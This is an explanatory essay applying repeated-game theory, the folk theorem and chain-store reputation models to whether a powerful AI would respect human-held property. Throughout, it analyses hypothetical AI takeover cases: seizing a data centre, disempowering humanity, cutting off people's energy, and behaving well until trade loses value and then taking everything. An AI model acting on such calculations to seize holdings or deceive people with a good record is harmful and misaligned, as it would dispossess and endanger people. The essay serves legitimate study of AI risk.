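# Reputation and repeated dealing as reasons for a powerful AI to respect what weaker parties hold

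## What would it mean for a powerful AI to respect what others hold?

A party strong enough to take what a weaker party owns often leaves it alone. Law and conscience explain much of this, but self-interest can explain some of it. The strong party may want to keep trading with the weak one, or may care how others will treat it once they hear what it has done. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this kind of restraint. People who study AI have borrowed the idea to ask whether AI systems far more capable than humans would have reason to leave human property alone.

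Suppose a company owns a data centre with specialised chips, an electricity contract and staff who know the building. An AI system buys computing time there. The AI has its own goals and could use every chip to pursue them. It could also break into the control systems and lock the staff out, and neither the company nor the police could ever get the site back. The AI is neither hostile to the company nor fond of it. Does it take the data centre or keep paying for computing time?

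*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the obvious way to work out whether an AI would gain by stealing someone's property, and objects that it generalises from one AI dealing with one person to many of each. The AI compares the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, with the value of whatever the owner would produce with it. As machines become cheaper and better than the people they replace, stealing becomes more attractive. But the calculation should also include how others would respond to hearing of the theft, such as the company's other customers, the AI's suppliers and any other AIs there may be. Their responses could reverse the answer.

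### Holdings, peers and observers

A *holding* is anything a party controls and wants to keep, such as the data centre, land, money or computing power. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked the writer Guive Assadi what people would still own in an economy where AIs did nearly all the work. Assadi answered that they would own land, ordinary companies, and the firms that supply computing power and data, or "basically anything except AI."

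A person's own body is a holding too. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, lists skin with garden fences, network firewalls and national borders, since each separates a living system from its surroundings. He also explains that negotiators need a safe place to walk away to. If the other side can reach into that place whenever the talks go badly, a walk-away price means nothing. The company can hold out for a better price on computing time only if it keeps its data centre after refusing a low offer. So trade on terms that the owner would freely accept requires the AI to leave the data centre alone during the negotiation.

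An AI *respects* a holding if it leaves it alone even though taking it would benefit the AI if there were no later consequences. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. If the chips are obsolete and the AI has no use for them, or if breaking in would take more resources than the site is worth, the company keeps its data centre, but the AI has not respected the company's holding. The data centre is then safe only until the AI's needs change or breaking in becomes easier.

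A *peer* is a party strong enough to impose a serious loss on the powerful AI. It could be another AI, a government, or a large group of people acting together. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) sort AI systems by their strength relative to humanity. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. A moderate-power system, in the wide range between, might win an all-out conflict with humans, but only at real risk to itself. On this scale, humanity as a whole is a peer of a moderate-power AI, even though the company that owns the data centre it runs on is not.

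A *dominant AI* is one that could overpower humanity and that no other AI could seriously hurt. If five high-power AIs were about equally strong, none of them would be dominant. The definition leaves open whether a dominant AI still wants anything from people. It might, for example, prefer to pay the staff who run the cooling system. Salib and Goldstein's description of high-power systems tends to combine being safe from people with not needing them, since they picture an AI that faces no risk from humans and may need nothing from them.

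Counting AIs also takes some care, because software is easy to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, address this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their site If Anyone Builds It. They treat any amount of machinery as a single AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows." By this definition, a thousand copies working towards the same end are one AI rather than peers of one another.

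Finally, an *observer* is anyone who learns how the strong party treated someone else and can act on it. A chip supplier that never learns of the seizure is not an observer, and neither is a newspaper reader who learns of it but can do nothing that affects the AI.

### Why an AI that does not care about the owner might hold back

The most direct reason is future trade with the owner. If the AI locks the staff out, it loses whatever it would have bought from them later. Salib and Goldstein use this point to argue for giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. They argue that each voluntary exchange leaves both sides better off, and that many small exchanges over the years can be worth more than one large theft. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might pay people to look after its server racks even if it could do the job better itself, because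 any computing power it used for maintenance would not be available for finding primes. This reason does not apply when the owner has nothing to sell.

Observers may react even if the owner has nothing to sell. A supplier that hears what happened to the data centre may ask for payment in advance, move its stock out of the AI's reach, or stop selling to the AI altogether. The AI then loses business with parties it never harmed. This happens only if the supplier concludes that the same thing could happen to its own warehouse, and it may not conclude that.

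Precedent matters to the AI because it owns things too. A successful seizure may make the next one easier, since everyone now has more reason to expect that others will join in or stand aside. Observers react to what one AI did when it took the data centre, but a precedent weakens the position of every owner, including an AI that merely looked on. Even someone who approved of the original theft might then find it easier to take from the AI that committed it.

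In the interview with Assadi, Filan sums up the deterrents somewhat differently: the direct losses from a fight, the danger of being next, and the loss of investment once people stop trusting that they will keep what they build. The danger of being next is the precedent reason. Lost investment is one form the observers' reaction can take, and it need not be a punishment. A firm may cancel a new chip factory only because it fears a seizure, but the AI still has fewer chips to buy. The losses from a fight are different because the AI suffers them in the act of taking, whatever anyone does afterwards.

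None of this requires the AI to be good. An AI might also spare the data centre because of its values, for example because it thinks theft is wrong or is fond of people, and it would then presumably do so even when nobody could find out. Whether developers can instil such values is a separate problem with a large literature. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about that problem. He compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect property rights.

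It is hard to separate the effects of incentives from those of values, since nearly everything known about how the strong treat the weak comes from humans, who have both. For example, nobody organises a campaign to seize the savings of left-handed people, but this could be because it would set a dangerous precedent or because most people would find it disgusting. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* raises this problem and adds that even the behaviour of sociopaths does not settle it, because they live among people with ordinary sympathies and act accordingly. The post suggests looking instead at groups that the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. It tentatively concludes that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, though it offers no systematic evidence.

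### The tools

A few ideas from the theory of repeated games, in which the same parties face the same kind of choice again and again, make the sums clearer. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016), a set of lecture slides from MIT, covers the standard framework. "Perfect monitoring" is the assumption that every player sees everything all the players have done so far, which is more than observers of a real break-in would see.

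| Tool | Meaning | In the data-centre case |
|---|---|---|
| Stage game | The single encounter that the parties play again and again | Each month the AI either takes the site or pays for computing time, and suppliers decide whether to sell to it |
| Equilibrium | A set of plans from which no party gains by departing alone | The AI keeps paying because suppliers would drop a thief; suppliers keep selling because the AI has not stolen |
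| Subgame perfection | A threat counts only if carrying it out would be rational when the time comes | After a seizure, would the suppliers really do better by refusing to sell? |
| Discount factor (δ) | The weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to a payoff one period later; near 1 means patient | At δ = 0.9, $100 next month counts as $90 today |
| Minmax value | The lowest payoff that all the others together can force a player down to when it responds as well as it can | What the AI still earns when everyone else does their worst |

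In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a buyer and a seller have agreed on a sale that no court will enforce. If both keep their word, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. The buyer is better off not paying whatever the seller does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), and the same is true of cheating for the seller. So in a single encounter, called the stage game, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat, although both would prefer that both keep their word.

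Repetition changes this because the parties can base their behaviour on past dealings. A buyer who cheats gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later period if the seller never trusts him again. The discount factor determines how much those later losses count.

Subgame perfection matters because an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. It requires each party's plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including the points after someone has broken the pattern. Suppose an AI's suppliers announce that they will never again sell to it if it seizes the data centre. If the AI believes them, it stays away. But once it has seized the data centre, a boycott would not undo the seizure and would lose the suppliers a large customer. If they would rather sell, the threat is empty, and a clever AI would work that out beforehand. As Manea notes, punishers may themselves suffer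 while they punish, so they need some incentive to go through with it, and no such incentive is possible if the punisher and the offender have identical payoffs. An AI's copies therefore cannot deter it by threatening punishment if they share its goal completely.

No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than its minmax value, because the player can always make its best reply in each period. This limits how severely others can punish it. In the buyer's game the minmax value is 1, because the buyer can refuse to pay if the seller refuses to deliver. An AI with its own power stations, chip factories and robots might do quite well even if the whole world refused to deal with it, and then others could not punish it much.

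Four quantities describe the AI's choice: *h* is what a seized holding yields the taker per period, *s* is what the taker's dealings with others yield it per period, *c* is the one-off cost of taking, and δ is the discount factor. A steady income of *h* that starts now is worth *h* + δ*h* + δ²*h* + … = *h*/(1 − δ). Suppose the data centre would bring the AI $5 million a month, seizing it would cost $20 million, and δ is 0.9. The income is then worth $50 million, so the seizure would bring a profit of $30 million if it had no later consequences. An AI that leaves the site alone under these conditions is respecting it. If the seizure cost $60 million instead, that cost alone would keep the AI away.

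The three incentives put different things at risk. Suppose that *s* is $8 million a month, with $1 million coming from the data-centre company and $7 million from everyone else. If the company stops trading with the AI, only the $1 million is at risk. Observers' reactions can put the other $7 million at risk. Precedent puts *h* and everything the AI already owned at risk, since someone may take those in turn.

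### The dispute

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs will need secure property among themselves and will therefore leave ours alone, for fear that theirs would be taken next. Hanson similarly hopes that robots that use the same law among themselves as with us would leave humans a comfortable retirement. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect one another's property while taking from humans, who could not enforce their claims. Salib and Goldstein expect gains from trade to keep the peace across a wide range of AI power, but concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would not have this reason to cooperate.

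The two camps partly agree about a dominant AI. Assadi accepts that an AI able to defeat humanity alone and rebuild an economy without help would have no instrumental reason to let people keep anything they own. He thinks such an AI is unlikely, while Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, say whether one will emerge is "a hard call." If several powerful AIs exist, the camps disagree about what the others would conclude from seeing one of them take a data centre from people.

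## When does the loss of future trade stop a strong party from taking?

An AI that seizes a data centre can no longer buy computing time from the company that ran it. How much this deters the AI depends on what the trade was worth, how much weight the AI gives the future, and whether the seizure brings a single gain or continuing ones. If the gains continue, a more patient AI can be more dangerous, because it gives more weight to those future gains as well as to the lost trade.

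### A gain that comes only once

Suppose the strong party takes something it can use only once, such as a stock of chips that it sells on. Its net gain, *G*, is what the stock fetches minus the cost of taking it. In return it loses trade worth *s* per period, starting next period. That lost trade is worth δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = δ*s*/(1 − δ) today, so the strong party respects the holding if

δ*s*/(1 − δ) ≥ *G*.

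Suppose the strong party gains *G* = 40 once by taking the chips, but loses trade worth *s* = 8 in every later round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, the lost trade is worth 32 at δ = 0.8, so it takes the chips. At δ = 0.9 the lost trade is worth 72, so it leaves them alone. It is indifferent at δ = *G*/(*G* + *s*), which is about 0.83 here. When the gain from taking comes only once, greater patience always strengthens the reason not to take.

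The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the trade will end anyway, perhaps because the AI finds another supplier. If that chance is one in ten each month, even an AI that cares about all months equally should count next month's trade at 0.9 of its value. An AI that expects to outgrow its suppliers soon therefore behaves like an impatient one.

*s* should include only the trade that would stop after a seizure, so it is easy to overstate. A robbed company may still have engineers who need wages, and exchanging work for immediate payment may well continue because it leaves both sides better off, even if one of them is a thief. Trade that depends on trust is more likely to stop, because nobody will deliver before payment, or build a new wing to order, for a customer that may seize the goods. If only 2 of the 8 depends on trust, the strong party risks losing only 18 at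 δ = 0.9 and takes the chips after all.

### What the folk theorem shows

A threat to stop trading deters the AI only if the sellers would go through with it. The main result in game theory about such threats is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future and make only credible threats. If the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any combination of average payoffs that they could reach in the stage game and that gives each of them more than its minmax value. In the example of the buyer and the seller whose sale no court will enforce, each side's minmax value is 1, so an equilibrium in which both keep their word and earn 3 each is possible.

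The theorem assumes that the players face the same game every round, with no known last round, and can see what everyone has done so far. These assumptions are enough for two players. For three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition they call full dimensionality, which means roughly that each player's payoff can rise or fall without the other players' payoffs moving with it.

One proof of the folk theorem needs a condition on the players' payoffs because punishing a cheat may also hurt the punishers. In this proof, the other players hold the cheat to its minmax value, the lowest payoff they can force on it, for a fixed number of periods. They then switch to an arrangement that rewards the punishers, and anyone who shirked is punished next. This fails if two players always gain and lose together, as an AI and its copies do. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith,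 1994) showed that the theorem holds as long as no two players rank all gambles over the possible outcomes in the same way.

Loss of trade is a simpler punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the economist James Friedman with an earlier version of the theorem in which the players respond to any breach by playing an equilibrium of the single encounter from then on. In our example, the buyer stops paying and the seller stops delivering. Nobody needs a reward for carrying this out, since a seller who expects no payment already does best by keeping the goods. A player who cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later period, so the threat works whenever δ is at least 0.5.

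However, people and companies come and go, while an AI might deal with a long succession of them. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin extended the theorem to this case in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (1990). In their opening example, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. Each newcomer first chooses whether to cooperate or cheat, and the long-lived player then responds. The newcomer cooperates because the long-lived player would punish cheating immediately. The long-lived player cooperates because later newcomers will know what it did. If both moved at once, or if the newcomer moved second, both would cheat every time.

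This result is encouraging in one way for an AI that deals with many owners, because no single owner has to be around for long. The theorem also doesn't need full dimensionality if there is only one long-lived player. But newcomers do only what is best for them in the one period they play, which limits how hard they can punish. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the newcomer has a move that would hold the long-lived player to a payoff of −2. That move is bad for the newcomer whatever the other side does, so no newcomer uses it, and the long-lived player can count on at least 0. Similarly, someone who deals with the AI once will refuse a bad bargain but won't turn down a good one to punish the AI for how it treated someone else, so an organised boycott would need some further incentive.

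The order of moves matters for holdings too. An owner who can decide whether to bring goods within the AI's reach can, like the newcomer, stay away from an AI with a bad record. But refusing to trade does not protect an owner whose land the AI could seize at any time.

The folk theorem shows that patient parties can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. In the buyer's and seller's game, cheating in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are, because neither gains by being the only one to keep its word. The same thing can happen with the data centre, without either side making a mistake given what it expects of the other. If the company expects to lose the site whatever it does, it stops maintaining the machines and moves out what it can. The AI then has little trade to lose and seizes the site, as the company expected.

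The theorem also covers arrangements that few owners would call respect. Suppose the seller always delivers, but the buyer pays only every second time. The buyer then averages 4 and the seller 1.5. Both get more than the 1 they would get if they stopped dealing, and at δ = 0.9 the threat to stop is enough to keep both to the arrangement. Similarly, a strong party could take part of an owner's output every year, as long as it leaves enough to make further production worthwhile. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the parties will reach.

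A known end date would rule out cooperation in a game like the buyer's and seller's, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that if the players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to cheat in all of them. In the last round there is no future trade to protect, so both cheat. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin add that people in experiments often cooperate when there are many rounds, which the argument does not explain. Still, a date after which an AI will no longer need people could damage trade well before it arrives.

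### When the seized holding keeps paying

A data centre differs from a stock of chips because it earns money every month for whoever controls it. Suppose a seizure costs *c* once and then yields *h* in every period, starting immediately. The net gain is now *h*/(1 − δ) − *c*, and the strong party respects the holding if the lost trade is worth at least that much. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

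δ*s* ≥ *h* − (1 − δ)*c*.

This condition is a direct calculation from those quantities, not a published theorem. Let *h* be 10, *s* be 8 and *c* be 50.

| δ | Net gain from seizure | Value of lost trade | What the strong party does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −17 | 19 | Leaves the holding alone because seizure costs too much |
| 0.90 | 50 | 72 | Respects it |
| 0.95 | 150 | 152 | Respects it, barely |
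| 0.99 | 950 | 792 | Takes it |

A party that respects the holding at δ = 0.9 takes it at δ = 0.99, with the switch at about 0.952. Rearranging the condition as δ*s* + (1 − δ)*c* ≥ *h* shows why. The left side is a weighted average of the trade income and the cost of seizure, and greater patience shifts weight from the cost to the trade. The immediate cost of 50 deters an impatient party, but a very patient one gives it little weight. It takes the holding because 10 a period from the holding exceeds 8 a period from trade.

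When the one-off cost of seizure is larger than one period's trade, a more patient strong party has less reason to respect the holding. Even an extremely patient party will still respect it if trade brings in more per period than the holding would. If the holding would bring in more, a patient enough party will take it.

In the data-centre example, at δ = 0.9, seizing the site brings the AI a profit of $30 million, while losing the company's $1 million a month of trade costs it only $9 million. The threat of losing that trade protects the company only if δ is between 0.75 and about 0.79. Below that range, the cost of breaking in is enough to deter the AI, and above it, the AI seizes the site. If all $8 million of the AI's monthly trade were at risk, the AI would respect the site at any δ above 0.75, because the trade is worth more than the $5 million a month the site would yield. Most of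 the protection against a patient AI therefore has to come from parties other than the owner.

This is consistent with the folk theorem, which links cooperation to more patience, because the theorem assumes that the same stage game repeats after any breach. A permanent seizure changes the game. The company no longer has a site to withhold, and the AI keeps an income even if nobody deals with it again, which raises its minmax value by *h*. Other parties can still make it lose *s*, but if *h* is larger than *s*, the AI is better off being punished than it was when it behaved well.

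*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2025) analyses a game in which a long-lived player meets new short-lived players each period, whose actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. In the usual reputation models, a patient player benefits from behaving well for many rounds until others expect it to continue, because the rewards last much longer than the effort. This reasoning fails if the game may well end before others are convinced. Luo finds that a reputation can then be useless even to a player who values all periods equally and whose every action others can see.

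The folk theorem itself needs an extra condition in Luo's model. If the long-lived player holds back, it gets a smaller payoff today plus the best available future, weighted by the chance that the game survives. This total must be at least as large as the payoff from giving in to temptation plus the worst future, weighted by the chance that the game survives that choice. If the condition fails, the best outcome is impossible however patient the player is. Luo can restore the value of reputation with a slightly stronger condition of this kind, but he must also assume that the short-lived players react only to their current belief about what sort of player they face. Without that assumption, the long-lived player may end up with almost nothing.

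Luo's result applies only partly to seizure. In both his model and a seizure, ending the game removes the later rounds in which good behaviour would have been rewarded. But in his model the long-lived player earns nothing after the game ends, so it has reason to keep the game going. An AI that seizes a data centre ends its dealings with the company and still collects *h* every month. It may therefore do better by ending the game, and a model in which the end always brings zero understates its incentive to seize.

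### A model of trade between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein built a formal model of the choice between trade and all-out conflict, with humans as one player and AIs as the other. Each can attack or ignore the other. An attack by the AI would permanently disempower or destroy humanity. Attacks by humans include switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

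| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers by assuming that a successful attacker gains whatever resources survive, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

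A promise not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it, no court would be left where the other could sue. But courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein return to their buyer and seller and suppose that either can now sue. If only one side performs, the court makes the other pay, and each ends up with 2. Without the court, the side that broke the contract would get 5 and the other would get 0. If both perform, each gets 3, so both now keep their word. The right to make contracts is therefore central to their proposal, and property and tort rights serve mainly to make contracts worth having.

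They then combine the two games, so that in every round each side can trade or attack. Trade gives each side 3 and leads to another round. An attack ends the game and gives the attacker 5,000 if the other side did not also attack. Over 1,667 rounds, trade adds up to 5,001 for each side, so two sides that expect at least that many rounds do better to keep trading than to attack.

This comparison gives future payoffs full weight. With a discount factor of δ per round, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is 300 at δ = 0.99. That total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and below that no number of rounds is enough. Salib and Goldstein are therefore wrong to say, in a footnote, that discounting would generally just mean more rounds before trade becomes the better choice.

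How much patience 0.9994 requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade once a day, it means giving next year's payoffs about 80% of the weight of today's, as many investors easily would. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone is that patient. The important quantity is the value of a year's trade relative to the value of a successful attack, and the model's numbers are too schematic for estimating it.

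A more serious problem is that the model gives the winner a fixed 5,000, while trade creates new wealth in every round. The winner would control power stations, factories and land that go on producing. If victory yielded just 4 per round for ever, trade at 3 per round would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein could reply that a world with trading partners grows faster than one without them. That may be true, but it is an assumption of the model.

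The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 regardless of what it has already earned. An AI that has traded for 1,000 rounds has earned 3,000, so it should end up with 8,000 if it then attacks and keeps its earlier gains. The same problem affects the three-round version in the article's appendix, where each round of cooperation earns 4 and a one-sided attack brings the attacker's total to 10. Cooperating in all three rounds earns 12, so it beats attacking. But an AI that traded twice, attacked in the last round and kept its earnings would have 18. An AI therefore still has a reason to attack at the end of a game with a fixed number of rounds. Salib and Goldstein accept that their main result requires a game with no predetermined end.

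Even with the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein assume, war is still an equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to attack, both attack. They describe the situation as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides want to cooperate but only if the other does too. They think cooperation is the natural choice because both sides gain so much more from it. The less trade is worth, the more confident each side must be that the other will cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000 in total, a side should trade if it is at least 17% sure that the other will, but if trade is worth 5,100, it needs to be at least 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they are dangerous, partly to build this confidence. Humans would be giving up labour that they could have taken for free, which is a more convincing sign of their intentions than a promise.

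They also cite evidence that trade makes violence between humans less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. This supports the general idea, but in these cases the people on both sides could do each other real harm and had similar skills to offer. The evidence is much less relevant to a party that could win easily and has many substitutes for its trading partner.

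Salib and Goldstein's model does not cover extremely powerful AIs. Contracts make a difference only for moderate-power AIs, a range that Salib and Goldstein argue is wide. To rise above it, they say, an AI would have to be so powerful that it faced almost no risk from a conflict or had no meaningful limits on what it could do.

The AI will take a holding as soon as its reasons to cooperate are worth less than the holding. Salib and Goldstein test for a later point, when those reasons disappear. With *h* at 10 and *s* at 8, a very patient AI still has plenty to gain from trade but takes the holding anyway. It could do this with far less power than they describe.

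Trade can also push an AI out of the middle range, since the AI may spend its earnings on becoming more capable. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI rights could then merely delay a conflict and make it worse for humans. They propose conditions on the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight, and heavy penalties for small violations. These penalties would work mainly by threatening the AI's property and future contracts, so they too depend on the AI still wanting something from the human economy.

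### What if human work loses its value?

So far *s* has stayed the same from one period to the next. It may shrink if AIs keep getting better at the work they pay people to do. Suppose trade with people is worth 20 this period and its value then falls by 10% each period, while a holding would yield 10 in every period. After seven periods the trade is worth 9.57, less than the 10 the holding would yield.

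The AI need not wait that long. Each period it can take the holding or wait. If it waits, it gives up *h* now but keeps next period's trade and delays the seizure cost *c*. If *c* is zero and δ is 0.9, the AI does best to seize the holding after five periods, because the trade due in the following period is worth 10.63, which is less than 10 after discounting. If *c* is 50, it does best to wait until the twelfth period. At δ = 0.99, the same cost delays the seizure only until the sixth, because a patient AI gains little by delaying the cost.

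In this example the AI behaves perfectly for years and then takes everything, though its goals never change. Its good record shows only that trade was worth more to it than the holding until then. If people could calculate the date of the taking as well as the AI could, those who sell on trust would have reason to stop beforehand, and the AI would have less to lose by acting early. Uncertainty about the date would slow this breakdown of trade, but would not stop the decline in *s* that causes it.

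The standard reply is that human work can still have value even if AIs are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of legal work is worth $500 to her. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, since she gives up less by doing them. Salib and Goldstein, following the economist Noah Smith, argue that their prime-hunting AI would hire people for the same reason.

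Whether the loss of future trade deters an AI from taking depends on which resource is scarce. A person has limited time, but an AI can copy itself, so its limits are more likely to be chips or energy. If chips are scarce, people are useful because they can do jobs such as maintaining buildings without using any. But people need energy, so if energy is scarce, an AI that can do a job with less of it than a human needs will do the job itself. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a more capable AI would end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power, and would then be short of chips instead.

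They also consider trade in property rather than work. An AI could buy land or machines that are worth more to it than to their owners. As they acknowledge, this gives it a reason to keep the peace only until it has bought what it wants. After that, trade gives it a reason to keep the peace only if people have work to sell.

Even if people always have some work to sell, comparative advantage does not make their property safe. It implies only that *s* stays above zero, whereas a very patient AI respects a holding only if *s* is at least as large as *h*. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty to do her tax return, the difference between $500 and $300. If Alice could seize Betty's house and rent it out for $10,000 a year, with no consequence except losing Betty's help, the loss of that gain would not stop her.

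Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people can become more valuable as AIs improve. A person who looks after the servers frees computing time, which is worth more to a more capable AI, so *s* may rise. But a more capable AI can also do more with the chips, power lines and land it could seize, so *h* rises too. Comparative advantage gives no reason to expect *s* to rise faster than *h*.

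## How does a strong party build a reputation in the chain-store models?

An AI that seizes a data centre risks most of its trade only if people it has never harmed expect it to rob them next. The chain-store models address how one act shapes what others expect later. In these models, a retailer builds a reputation for fighting to frighten off competitors, but the same mathematics applies to a reputation for honouring property.

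### Selten's paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten described the game in 1978. A chain store has a monopoly in each of several towns. In one town after another, a potential competitor (the entrant) decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain store either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the game these payoffs, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

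| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | *a* |
| The entrant comes in and the store shares | *b* | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

If there is only one town, the store shares the market, because getting 0 is better than the −1 it would get from fighting. The entrant foresees this and wouldn't believe a threat to fight, so it comes in.

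With 20 towns, the store would gain from fighting the first entrant if that scared away enough later ones. If *a* is 2, it would lose 1 on the fight and gain 2 from each later entrant it scared away. But in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 entrants come in, the store never fights, and it earns nothing. The reasoning is the same as the reasoning that rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Everyone knows that the 20th town is the last, so the store has no one left to deter there and shares whatever has happened before. A fight in the 19th town would therefore achieve nothing, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

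Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out a strange implication. Even if the store had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market, because on this reasoning past behaviour is no guide to future behaviour. Selten found it more natural for the store to fight early entrants and share only near the end, so he called the result a paradox.

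If the series of towns is endless, there is no last town and the paradox doesn't arise. With Kreps and Wilson's payoffs, a threat to fight every entrant is credible if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + *a*), or one third if *a* is 2. But Milgrom and Roberts show that this doesn't explain much, because it is also an equilibrium for every entrant to come in and the store never to fight, and there are infinitely many other equilibria in between.

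### How a small doubt changes the game

Kreps and Wilson kept the known last town but made entrants slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. With a small probability *p*, the store prefers fighting to sharing, getting 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing. Otherwise it has the payoffs in the table. Kreps and Wilson call these two types "strong" and "weak", but even the weak store is the powerful party here, so "tough" and "ordinary" are clearer names. The store knows its own type, while entrants know only *p* and what the store did in earlier towns.

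The store's reputation is the probability that entrants currently give to its being tough. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium a tough store always fights, so sharing even once proves that the store is ordinary. If *n* entrants are left, counting the one who is now deciding, the reputation changes as follows:

- If the entrant stays out, the reputation remains at *p*.
- If the entrant comes in and the store fights, the reputation rises to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or stays at *p* if *p* is already higher.
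- If the entrant comes in and the store shares, the reputation falls to zero and never recovers.

An entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ, comes in if *p* is below it, and stays out with probability 1/*a* if the two are equal. Because *b* is less than 1, *b*ⁿ is tiny when many entrants are left, so even a slight reputation keeps them out early on.

An ordinary store always shares with the last entrant. Before that, it is certain to fight if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it fights with probability

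*p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) / [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].

This formula comes from making both the store and the next entrant indifferent between their options. If an ordinary store with a low reputation always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, so the next entrant would come in anyway and the store would have lost money for no benefit. If an ordinary store always shared, a fight would prove that the store was tough, so an ordinary store would gain a lot by fighting. The store therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, where the next entrant is indifferent between coming in and staying out. That entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*, which is worth *a* × 1/*a* = 1 to the store, exactly the cost of the fight.

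The entry threshold follows from the same balance. A firm that enters expects to earn *b* minus the probability of a fight. For a fight to raise the reputation from *p* to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the overall probability of a fight, from either kind of store, has to be *p*/*b*ⁿ⁻¹. When *p* is more than *b*ⁿ, this probability is more than *b*, so the expected payoff from entering is negative.

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which *p* is 1/10 and *b* is 1/2. The last two rows of the table assume that the chain store has fought every entry so far.

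| Entrants left | Reputation needed to deter | Actual reputation | What the entrant does | Chance that an ordinary store would fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.10 | Stays out | 1 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.10 | Stays out | 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Comes in | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either | 0 |

Everyone stays out until three entrants are left. The third-from-last entrant comes in because the overall chance of a fight is only 40% (a 10% chance that the store is tough, plus a 90% chance that it is ordinary times the one-third chance that an ordinary store fights). If an ordinary store then shares, everyone knows it is ordinary, and the last two entrants come in as well. If it fights, its reputation (the probability that it is tough) rises to 25%. The second-last entrant may then stay out, in which case the reputation doesn't change and the last entrant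 comes in.

With 20 towns and *a* at 2, an ordinary store earns 34 on average instead of nothing, because the first 17 entrants stay away. They haven't seen the store fight, so they still think there is only a one in ten chance that it is tough. They stay out because they know that even an ordinary store would have good reason to fight while so many other entrants were still to come.

The initial doubt can be much smaller than this. If *b* is 1/2 and entrants see one chance in a thousand that the store is tough, only the last nine might enter. At one chance in a million, only the last 19 might. The entrants' potential gain matters more. If *b* is 0.9, so that entrants gain nine times as much from peaceful entry as they lose in a fight, then even at *p* = 1/10 the last 21 might enter, and a store with 20 towns deters nobody at the start.

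The store also needs some patience. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary store gives way to the first challenger if its discount factor is below 1/(*a* + 1), because it then values future monopoly profits too little.

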